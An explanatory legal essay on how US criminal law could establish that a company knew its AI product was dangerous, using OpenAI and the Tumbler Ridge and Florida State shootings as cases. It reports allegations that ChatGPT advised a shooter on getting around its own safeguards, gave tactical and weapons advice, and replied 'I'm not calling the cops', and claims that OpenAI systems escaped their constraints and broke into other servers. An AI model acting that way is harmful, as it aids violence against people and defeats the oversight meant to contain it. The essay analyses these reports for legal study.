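# Corporate knowledge and criminal responsibility when AI systems contribute to deaths

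## What it means in criminal law for a company to know something

Corporate criminal liability allows a court to convict a company of a crime, whether or not it also convicts anyone who works there. American state courts were working out how to apply criminal law to companies in the nineteenth century, but the rule that federal courts now use to decide when a company is guilty dates from a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railroad. In *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, Thomas traces how this rule, that companies answer for "the knowledge and purposes of their agents", spread from a single railroad statute to nearly all of federal criminal law.

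When a chatbot or driving system contributes to a death, prosecutors may ask whether the company that deployed it knew of the danger. In a current example from Florida, Attorney General James Uthmeier has accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of facilitating a deadly mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Uthmeier sued the company on June 1, 2026. He had already opened an investigation, which grew to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The lawsuit and the investigation may well draw on the same documents. But proving that a company "knew" is harder in criminal court than in civil court, and the word may have a narrower meaning in criminal law.

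### The guilty act and the mental state

A conviction ordinarily requires both a guilty act (actus reus) and the mental state specified for the crime (mens rea). *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practicing lawyers, points out that the mental state must exist at the time of the act. So what a company learns by reading a user's chats after a death cannot make it guilty of that death, though it may matter a great deal in deciding whether the company is guilty of a later one.

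A failure to act, or omission, can count as the guilty act. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a set of model criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, an omission is enough only if the statute defining the crime expressly makes it so or another law imposes a duty to act. How prosecutors describe what a company did therefore matters. Keeping a chatbot on the market is conduct, but not calling the police about a user is an omission, so the prosecutor has to find a duty to act.

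The Code is only a model, but England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states where it has influenced the provisions on mental states. The U.S. Supreme Court also uses the Code's vocabulary for federal crimes. Its 2021 decision in *Borden v. United States*, about which offenses count as violent felonies, lists the same four mental states in descending order of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

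An invented case shows how they differ. A company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A pharmacist warns the company that the chatbot mixes up two drugs with similar names, and that a patient who follows its answer could die. One product manager has the power to switch the feature off but leaves it on, and a patient dies.

The manager acted with *purpose* only if they left the feature on in order to kill patients, which a company's files are unlikely to show.

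*Knowledge* has one definition for facts and another for results. A person knows a fact by being aware that it exists, and knows a result by being aware that it is practically certain to follow. If the manager tries out the chatbot and watches it confuse the drugs, the manager knows of the defect. That is still some way from knowing that anyone will die, because most patients might spot the mistake, or a pharmacist might catch it at the counter. To know of the death in the Code's sense, the manager would need to have seen something like usage records showing thousands of patients acting on the wrong answer every week, and to have concluded that a death was all but inevitable. (Taken literally, this definition would catch any large carmaker, since a firm that sells millions of cars can be practically certain that some of them will kill people. Prosecutors do not treat selling cars as murder,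 and it's not obvious how the same words should apply to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.)

*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Here the manager reads the letter, thinks it may well be right, realizes that somebody could die, and leaves the feature on until after a product launch. The Code also requires that disregarding the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same position. A manager who kept the feature running because it also caught many dangerous prescriptions could argue that the risk was justified, but protecting a launch date would be a weak justification.

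A *negligent* manager never saw the danger, perhaps because the letter sat unopened, or because the manager skimmed it and took it for a complaint about spelling. Under the Code, this is criminal negligence only if the manager should have perceived a substantial and unjustifiable risk and the failure to perceive it was a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is a higher standard than the ordinary carelessness that supports a lawsuit.

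Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Borden* draws the main line between knowledge and recklessness. In the passage reproduced in the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021), people who act recklessly or negligently care too little about a risk of injury, whereas those who act purposely or knowingly make "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm." For companies, the line between recklessness and negligence may matter more often, because only negligence requires no awareness. Diamantis (2019) notes in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that recklessness involves a *known* risk, so a prosecutor who charges recklessness still has to show that someone was aware of the risk.

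Some further rules in the Code make the prosecutor's task easier than these definitions suggest. Proof of a more culpable state always satisfies a requirement for a lesser one. Where a statute names no mental state, recklessness will do. The defendant does not usually have to know that the conduct was illegal. And for facts, though the Code does not extend this to results, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. (Courts also reach people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it, which they call willful blindness.)

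Criminal law also requires less for knowledge than philosophy does. Most philosophers want a belief to have good grounds before they call it knowledge. Diamantis points out that in criminal law any true belief will do. This weakens a defense that companies are likely to raise, that a warning was unverified. If the pharmacist's letter convinced the manager, it doesn't matter that the letter offered no proof, except that the thin evidence makes it harder to persuade a jury that the manager was convinced.

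### Why a civil finding that a company "knew" does not settle the matter

The US Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every fact that makes up the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, including the mental state. A civil plaintiff usually needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. Punitive damages generally require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the two. *Criminal Liability and Civil Liability*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives admittedly oversimplified figures of 51 percent for a preponderance, 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence, and 95 percent for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. On those figures, if the evidence makes it 85 percent likely that the manager read and believed the pharmacist's letter, the patient's family should win its lawsuit on that point, including for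 punitive damages, but a criminal jury should acquit.

So a prosecutor cannot use the family's civil verdict as proof of guilt. The blog post gives two reasons, the lower standard of proof in civil cases and the defendant's right to have a criminal jury find the facts. The Restatement of Judgments, a summary of American case law, gives the general rule in *§ 28 Exceptions to the General Rule of Issue Preclusion* that an earlier finding does not bind the loser if the winner now carries a significantly heavier burden of proof. Civil law also sometimes uses a broader meaning of knowledge, treating a company as if it had known what it *should* have known, which is called constructive knowledge. Under the Code, failing to know what it should have known is at most negligence.

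A criminal conviction generally binds the defendant in later civil suits. An acquittal doesn't protect the defendant there, because the U.S. Supreme Court has held that the government may raise the same issue again under a lower standard. But a civil loss can block a prosecution if the government was the party that lost. Easterbrook (2016), in *United States v. Egan Marine Corp*, considered a barge explosion near Chicago that killed a deckhand in 2005. The United States first sued the tug's owner for damages, on the theory that the captain had told the deckhand to warm a pump with a propane torch. The judge found that the evidence did not show, even under the civil standard, that the deckhand had been using a torch. The government prosecuted anyway and won before a different judge, who sentenced the captain to six months in prison and the company to three years' probation, and made them jointly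 liable for almost $6.75 million in restitution. The appeals court reversed both convictions, reasoning that if the government cannot prove a fact under the civil standard, it cannot prove that fact under the stricter criminal one.

A Florida state court would not have to follow that ruling. Still, a state that sues a company over what it knew, and may also prosecute it over the same thing, takes some risk by trying the civil case first. The state could also gain documents by doing so. Easterbrook observed that civil litigants can demand far more evidence from each other than the parties to a criminal case can, and that the government could then use that evidence in both cases. Prosecutors can therefore use emails and test logs from the lawsuit at the criminal trial, even though they cannot use the verdict.

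### What a conviction does to a company

A court cannot imprison a company, so it mostly takes money from it and supervises it. Federal courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. They fined 71 percent of them, put 76 percent on probation and ordered 16 percent to build a compliance program. The median fine was $500,000, but the average was about $38 million because a few fines were enormous. Nearly all the organizations pleaded guilty, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Section* lists only nine jury convictions. (These figures leave out deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets set conditions.) Government agencies may also exclude a convicted company from public contracts. The largest example involving deaths is BP's guilty plea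 to eleven counts of manslaughter, among other crimes, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty* gives the sentence as $4 billion, five years' probation and outside monitors for safety and ethics. Prosecutors can also charge a company's officers, but they have to prove each person's own act and mental state, and the punishment can be prison. BP's guilt rested on its admission that two supervisors had been negligent, and prosecutors also charged those two with manslaughter, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*. They later dropped the manslaughter charges against both men, but the company's conviction stood.

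### Why a company is a hard case

In the medicine chatbot example, one manager read the pharmacist's letter, but in a real company one person seldom has all the relevant information. The letter might go to a contractor who handles customer complaints. An automated test might record the wrong answers in a database that no one opens. Another team might have the figures for how many patients ask about the drug. Together, these would show that a death was coming, but it's possible that nobody ever combined them.

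Diamantis uses an example to illustrate the difference between information and knowledge. Someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have at least five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you don't know that you are six cents short until you add up the amounts. Diamantis argues that the law has never properly dealt with this difference, and that its current rules either count none of a company's scattered information as knowledge or risk counting all of it. A company has no mind that could put its information together. Judges know this, and the Supreme Court has described the corporate person as a fiction that courts are to act on as if it were fact.

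In practice, federal prosecutors usually look for one employee who had the entire required mental state, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). The law firm gives the example of an employee who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor, unaware of a conflict that a colleague knows about. The colleague has never heard of the certificate, so neither has lied. Thomas considers this the worst gap in the law because people most readily blame an organization when the wrong is spread throughout it, and that is when prosecutors are least likely to find one employee with the entire mental state.

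Thomas expects decisions by algorithms to make it even harder to trace a wrong to a single offender. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) argues that existing doctrine limits a firm's knowledge to what its agents know, although a firm that connects a language model to its own records can retrieve far more information, much faster, than its staff could remember. This undermines the excuse that nobody could have found a warning, but it does not identify anyone who did.

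### Three questions inside "the company knew"

A journalist or plaintiff who says a company knew its product was dangerous may be answering any of three questions, but a prosecutor has to answer all three.

1. *What information did the company hold?* This is a question about records: which letters, test results and flagged conversations existed, on what date, and who or what processed them.
2. *Whose awareness counts as the company's?* This is a question of law, and the answer varies by country and sometimes by court. Most American courts attribute to a company the mental state of an employee acting in the course of the job (respondeat superior), and a few have been willing to add together what several employees knew (collective knowledge).
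3. *How certain did that awareness have to be?* The crime charged decides this. For some charges the prosecutor must show practical certainty that a person would die, for others awareness of a serious risk, and for a few no awareness at all.

A company can hold information without anyone there being certain of it, and it may be unclear whose awareness counts as the company's. If the pharmacist's letter reached only the contractor's complaints desk, the company held the information, but whether the reader's awareness counts as the company's is open to argument. If the chief executive read the letter and took the pharmacist for a crank, it is clear whose awareness is at issue, but the prosecutor's difficulty is that the executive didn't believe the warning. If software scored the letter as 90 percent likely to describe a real danger and no one looked at the score, the company held fairly good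 information, but no person had any degree of certainty about it.

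## Establishing what the company's systems and staff saw

A prosecutor trying to prove what a company knew before a death has to begin with its internal records, most of which stay private until a court orders their release. Part of the record is now public for two shootings whose perpetrators used ChatGPT. OpenAI confirms that its staff reviewed the account of the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months before the attack. There is much less public evidence that its staff saw anything before the shooting at Florida State University, yet that was the shooting that led prosecutors to open a criminal investigation of the company.

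### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government says 27 people were wounded.

Within two weeks, OpenAI confirmed that its misuse-detection systems had flagged her account in June 2025 and that it had banned her without telling the police (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The fullest official account came in a February 26 letter from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. O'Leary wrote that after the automated detection, human reviewers assessed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found no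 "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

So by OpenAI's own account, at least one person saw at least some of the conversations. How much that person read is less clear, because O'Leary said the decision was based on "what we could see at that time."

The press has reported more than the company has confirmed. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took her writing as a sign of real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had considered a referral, but that her activity did not amount to a credible and imminent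 risk of serious physical harm to others.

If this report is right, a prosecutor could show that some employees believed the danger was real. The people who made the decision could answer that they had heard the argument and honestly disagreed. Who made the decision therefore matters a great deal, and the two sides contradict each other about it.

In lawsuits filed in April 2026, victims' families alleged that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leadership chose to deactivate the account instead, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. One complaint, on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old, Maya Gebala, gives the reason for the automated flag as "gun violence activity and planning." Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes thirty further complaints from September. In these the plaintiffs allege that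 the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team. They allege "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ratified it. (Lawyers use that phrase for something that a plaintiff believes but cannot yet support with direct evidence.)

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, but he did not identify anyone who took part in the decision. He was also describing the reporting lines of September 2026, and a prosecutor would need those of June 2025.

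The plaintiffs also allege that the investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people." It matters a great deal whether those words come from an internal document or from the plaintiffs' lawyers. If an investigator wrote them in June 2025, someone at OpenAI had concluded that the threat was credible, which met half of the company's own test. The other half was imminence, and OpenAI could still argue that nobody thought an attack was about to happen. The attack came eight months later, which gives that argument some support.

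After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the police had released her name. O'Leary did not say whether any automated system had flagged it before then. The families allege that OpenAI failed to act on the account. Their allegation may be a good argument for carelessness, but it does little to prove knowledge unless a record shows that an employee found the account earlier.

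O'Leary also told the minister that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new ones. In late April Altman apologized to the town in a letter that acknowledged "the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered," as quoted by Fortune (2026), and said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The apology confirms that the company did not alert the police, but it does not show whether Altman had heard of the account in June 2025.

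### The lawsuits and the chat logs

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit on March 9, 2026, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*). The April and September suits followed in federal court in San Francisco. In mid-September OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On September 21 the province itself sued in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That claim is about causation and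 is much harder to prove than it sounds.

Details of the conversations became public in stages. In September the American magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. In November the magazine, citing several unnamed people, alleged that ChatGPT had also given her advice about weapons accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

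On December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge handling the cases, rejected a bid by OpenAI and Altman to keep the logs sealed, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the police investigation of the shooting and British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She withheld only a narrow set of passages, including those with operational guidance on weapons and explosives. Outsiders therefore still cannot check the November report against the logs.

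Five days later, the court released complaints with most of the quotations restored. *Barbie with a body count* (Johnson, 2026) describes an exchange from the spring of 2025 in which Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT replied that dark thoughts without any intention to act on them are more common than people realize. She objected that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. In another exchange, she named a shopping mall and wrote that she was going to attack it. ChatGPT's reply included "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in."

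These passages prove what one user typed and what the software generated in return, not what OpenAI knew. For the company's knowledge, the dates matter more than the wording. The spring 2025 exchange came before the ban, so the June reviewers may have seen it. Johnson also describes a conversation from about six months before the attack, around August 2025, in which Van Rootselaar asked how people online would see her afterwards. That conversation was presumably on the second account. If the exchange about the mall also took place after June, OpenAI's version of events implies that no employee read it until after the attack had killed eight people.

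### Florida State University

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and said they would seek the death penalty. A reporter who obtained Ikner's chat logs wrote in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) that ChatGPT had given Ikner tactical advice just before he opened fire.

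OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told Schneider (2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*) that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, that it had not encouraged illegal activity, and that the company had volunteered information to law enforcement. Both descriptions of the chats could be accurate, since publicly available facts can still be tactical advice to someone who is about to shoot. But even if OpenAI completely lost this dispute over what ChatGPT supplied to Ikner, a prosecutor would still have to show that a person at the company had been aware of something relevant.

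Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general, announced the criminal investigation on April 21, 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the logs. He relied on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as being as guilty as the person who commits it, and said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the records the state demanded by subpoena.

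For the period from March 1, 2024 to April 17, 2026:

- all policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm others
- all policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm themselves
- all policies and internal training materials on cooperating with law enforcement, including policies for reporting possible past, present or future crimes
- where a policy changed during the period, every version and the dates of change

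For each of three days (March 1, 2024, October 1, 2024 and April 17, 2025):

- an organization chart of executives, directors, department heads and senior managers
- a list of all employees "within ChatGPT," with their departments and their titles or roles

On the shooting itself, the state asked only for media and statements that OpenAI had already released to the public.

Little on this list could prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner. It includes no request for employees' messages, automated flags on Ikner's account, or any record that a person reviewed the account. Investigators may have obtained such evidence another way, or may have planned to request it once they knew whose files to search. The last date for the organization charts is the day of the shooting, which suggests that investigators were working out who held which job at the time. Still, a case built on this list alone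 would be about OpenAI's rules rather than whether it knew of a particular danger.

Uthmeier's civil lawsuit of June 1 names both OpenAI and Altman. Bond describes it as the first lawsuit any state has brought against the company, and says its main claim is that OpenAI failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous while marketing it as safe, even for children. On September 28, Uthmeier asked the court for an injunction that would bind OpenAI before any trial. He filed the request in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The injunction would halt work on new models until OpenAI adds safety measures, as Kveglis (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and would restrict how ChatGPT operates in Florida.

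The grounds for the injunction are in tension with the theory that OpenAI knew what its product was doing. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Uthmeier cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and broke into other organizations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Those incidents are unrelated to the shooting, and a company can be unaware of one danger while fully aware of another. But a defense lawyer would probably quote the state's own description of a company that had lost track of its systems.

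Rohrer makes clear that the injunction request belongs to the civil case. A judge could grant it without deciding whether OpenAI committed a crime. The criminal investigation was still open in September 2026, and no charges against OpenAI had been reported by early December. Earlier in September, Uthmeier said he would push for new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

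### What each kind of record can prove

*Policies* show what a company thought worth looking for and what it told its staff to do about it, but not whether anyone followed them. OpenAI's referral threshold in June 2025 could help either the prosecution or the defence. O'Leary wrote that the newer criteria allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, which suggests that the older ones gave those details a lot of weight. A reviewer could then have found a conversation frightening and still have followed the rules by not reporting it. That helps the reviewer, but the threshold might hurt the company if a memo turned up in which someone warned that it would miss dangerous people. Prosecutors can use the dates of policy changes to narrow the search for such a memo, since companies seldom rewrite a safety rule without somebody first writing down what is wrong with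 it.

*Organization charts* show who had the power to act and whom to question, but they contain no evidence of what anybody knew. In the dispute over Lehane's role, a chart from June 2025 could show whether the investigators reported to Lehane, Kwon or someone else, but it could not rule out informal contact such as a phone call.

*Review tickets* are the records a moderation system creates when it sends a conversation to a person. Contents vary between companies, but a ticket usually contains the time, the reason for the flag, the reviewer's name and the decision. The best also preserve the text the reviewer had on screen. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a ticket might settle how much of the spring 2025 conversation anyone read. In the Florida State case, the absence of any ticket would be strong evidence in OpenAI's favor, provided the company could show it had not deleted one.

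*Internal messages* are the best evidence of belief, because people tell their colleagues what they think. If an employee wrote in June 2025 that Van Rootselaar was likely to kill someone, the message would be nearly direct proof of what that employee believed. The prosecutor would then have to show that a person with authority read the message and took it seriously. Courts are willing to order quite broad disclosure of this kind of material. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to hand over an executive's personal journal (Schliep, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*).

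*Chat logs* are the easiest of these records to misread, for the reason already given. Privacy concerns have not kept the logs out of court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that a judge in the copyright litigation made OpenAI share 20 million conversations. She found that removing identifying details and restricting access protected users enough. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argued that the logs were protected by the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when companies may disclose users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24. Even where the Act applies, prosecutors can obtain messages with a warrant.

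A company also has fewer grounds than a person for withholding its records, because American law gives it no right against self-incrimination.

### Messages with lawyers

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. This could matter at OpenAI because, according to Kwon, its investigators and legal department share a boss and work together on the standards for calling the police. A lawyer may well have taken part in the June 2025 debate.

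In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers, but that it protects only the communication, not the underlying facts. An investigator could decline to reveal what they told a lawyer about Van Rootselaar's account, but could not use the privilege to avoid saying what they had read in it. Copying a lawyer into a conversation between engineers does not make it privileged. When a message mixes legal advice with an ordinary safety decision, courts generally ask which purpose was the main one, and judges can reasonably disagree about that.

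A company can also lose the privilege. The privilege does not cover advice that a client sought in order to commit a crime or fraud, although nothing public suggests that this exception would apply to either shooting. Waiver is a more realistic risk. If OpenAI's executives defended themselves by saying that the lawyers had approved the decision not to call the police, the company would normally have to reveal what the lawyers said.

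OpenAI has already fought over privilege in the copyright litigation, where authors and newspapers sought its messages with lawyers about deleting pirated data. The plaintiffs hoped the messages would show a *knowing* violation of the law, so a homicide prosecutor might face a similar dispute. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein said the privilege might protect the messages, but it was "not a good look" for OpenAI to have changed its position, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

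In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the privilege would probably prevent prosecutors from seeing the lawyers' analysis of whether OpenAI could or should call the police. That loss matters because a lawyer's memo might contain the clearest statement of the risk. But prosecutors should still be able to obtain the ticket, the engineers' messages and testimony from the people who read the chats.

### Improvements made afterwards

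Companies usually fix things after a disaster. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a fix would have made the earlier injury less likely, the other side may not use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. The usual justification is that companies would otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. Florida has a similar rule. The federal rule's wording is not limited to civil cases, though nearly all the decisions that interpret it are from civil cases.

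The rule still allows a prosecutor to use a later improvement to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. It also governs only what a court admits as evidence, so it does not stop investigators from demanding the documents. Florida's subpoena, for example, covers a full year of policies after the shooting.

The rule applies only to measures taken after the injury, so the dates in O'Leary's letter matter. O'Leary promised some improvements, such as better detection of banned users who return, and those are plainly later measures. But O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its referral criteria. The letter is dated only sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge attack, so at least part of that work must have come before the attack, and the rule would not exclude that part. In a case about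 the Florida State shooting, the same work would be a later measure if it took place after April 17, 2025, and the rule would then exclude it as proof of fault.

The statement that OpenAI *would* now refer the account is harder to classify. A defense lawyer would call it part of the improvement, while a prosecutor would call it an assessment of a past decision. Many courts treat a company's later analysis of what went wrong as separate from the repairs. Even if a court admitted the statement, it would show what OpenAI thought in February 2026, when everyone knew what Van Rootselaar had done, whereas the legal question is what people thought before the attack.

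The work on the criteria might yield better evidence than that sentence does. The banned account was already in OpenAI's files, so if the company adopted looser criteria before February 10, 2026, the account might have met them. A prosecutor would want to know what day the criteria changed, and whether anyone then reviewed the old cases and saw this one again.

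## Choosing a homicide charge and the mental state it requires

A memo that would convict a company of one kind of homicide may fall well short for another, so prosecutors have to choose an offense before they can tell whether the records prove enough. When nobody at the company wanted anyone to die, the realistic choices are reckless homicide, involuntary manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. All of these punish the company for its own conduct. (Florida's attorney general has so far talked about OpenAI as an accomplice to murder, which is a different theory with different problems.)

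### How a company can commit homicide

For a long time, many courts thought a corporation couldn't commit homicide. Swigert and Farrell (1980), in *Corporate Homicide*, describe an 1846 English case in which the court allowed a criminal charge against a railroad for destroying property, but said that offenses against the person required a human agent. Many American statutes posed another obstacle because they define homicide as killing "another human being," which seems to imply that the killer is human too. Ford made this argument in Indiana in the late 1970s and lost because the state had recently revised its code to make corporations criminally liable.

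Courts now generally accept that a legislature can make companies liable for homicide, so whether a company can be charged with homicide depends on each state's code. California's Penal Code defines "person" to include a corporation. After seven construction workers died at a power plant project near Fresno in 1981, a grand jury indicted Granite Construction for manslaughter. The company argued that a corporation could not commit homicide, but a court of appeals disagreed (Maakestad, 1987, *Redefining Corporate Crime*).

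Florida's general definition of a person also includes corporations. In 1999, Miami prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance contractor, with 110 counts each of murder and manslaughter over oxygen generators it had sent aboard a ValuJet airliner that caught fire and crashed. SabreTech later pleaded no contest to a hazardous waste offense and prosecutors dropped the homicide counts, so no jury considered them.

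### What each charge requires

*Reckless homicide* requires awareness of the risk. Indiana's code describes recklessness as "plain, conscious, and unjustifiable disregard" of possible harm. At an AI company, a prosecutor would need to find someone who realized that people could die and went ahead anyway, like the manager in the medicine chatbot example who believes the pharmacist's letter but waits until after the product launch to act on it.

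The meaning of *involuntary manslaughter* varies by state. California's statute covers a death caused by a lawful but potentially deadly act done "without due caution and circumspection." Courts there read this as requiring criminal negligence, which means that the defendant created a high risk of death or great bodily injury and that a reasonable person would have known it. A manager who left the pharmacist's letter unopened might be guilty under this test if ignoring safety mail was a serious enough failure.

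Florida's manslaughter statute covers killing "by the act, procurement, or culpable negligence of another." Under the state's standard jury instructions, culpable negligence must be "gross and flagrant," and the defendant "must have known, or reasonably should have known" that the conduct was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. The word "likely" could cause difficulty in a chatbot case. Any one conversation is very unlikely to end in a killing, but a few killings may be likely across hundreds of millions of users. The prosecutor and the company would therefore disagree about whether to assess the risk across all users, as the prosecutor would prefer, or for just one.

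*Criminally negligent homicide* is a lesser offense in some states, including New York and Texas. It requires no awareness of the risk, only a gross failure to perceive it. In 1986 Texas prosecutors used it against two Austin companies after trench collapses buried three workers alive, according to Maakestad. But the danger has to be one that a reasonable company would have seen. After an explosion killed six workers at a Warner-Lambert chewing gum factory in 1976, New York prosecutors charged the company with both manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. An appellate court dismissed the indictment because the company could not have foreseen the actual cause of the blast. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could not prove their case against an AI company just by showing that it should have expected its product to do some kind of harm.

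Internal warnings still help a prosecutor who charges negligence, because they show what a reasonable company would have noticed and how serious the failure to notice it was.

### Ford's acquittal

On August 10, 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana. The car burst into flames, and Judy Ulrich, 18, her sister Lynn, 16, and their cousin Donna, 18, died. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, for which the maximum penalty was a $30,000 fine.

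Ford objected that Indiana had made companies criminally liable only after Ford built the car. According to TIME's *A charge of company crime*, the judge let the case go ahead because the prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, said the crime was leaving the cars on the road while knowing about their defects, not designing them. Ford had announced a recall of 1.5 million Pintos two months before the crash. Waters (2017), in *The Case of the Exploding Pinto*, explains that the judge narrowed the recklessness question to whether Ford had carried out that recall too slowly. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) notes that Ford's lawyer, James Neal, defended the car as well as the recall because he worried that jurors would think the design was on trial anyway.

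Cosentino wanted to prove that Ford had known the fuel tanks of early Pintos were likely to rupture, and had decided after a cost-benefit analysis not to install a $6.65 part. Much of his evidence never reached the jury because, according to TIME's *For Ford, for Petersen—and for victory in a Pinto trial*, Judge Harold Staffeldt admitted only evidence about the 1973 model. That excluded Ford's crash tests of earlier models. Neal then produced witnesses who said Judy Ulrich had told them before she died that her car was standing still. That meant the van had hit it at about 50 miles per hour, which Neal argued no subcompact could withstand. The jury deliberated for 25 hours and acquitted Ford in March 1980. Waters reports that some jurors said afterwards that they thought Ford had been negligent, but that negligence was not enough to convict under Indiana's homicide law.

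Richard Epstein, a law professor, thought the case should never have gone to trial. In *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, he argues that under civil law, manufacturers are supposed to weigh the cost of safety measures against the harm they prevent, so criminal law should not punish them for doing so. On this view, Cosentino needed to show that Ford's own staff believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. Ford's chief engineer on the Pinto testified that he thought the best way to protect the fuel tank was to keep it far from the passengers, roughly where Ford had put it.

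An AI company could use the same argument to defend a memo that weighs the harm a chatbot might do against its usefulness. It is a good argument about design, but it seems weaker for the weeks after Ford had agreed to modify the cars. It would also require prosecutors to prove more than recklessness usually does. Under most readings of the Model Penal Code, the defendant must be aware of the risk, but the jury decides whether the risk was justified.

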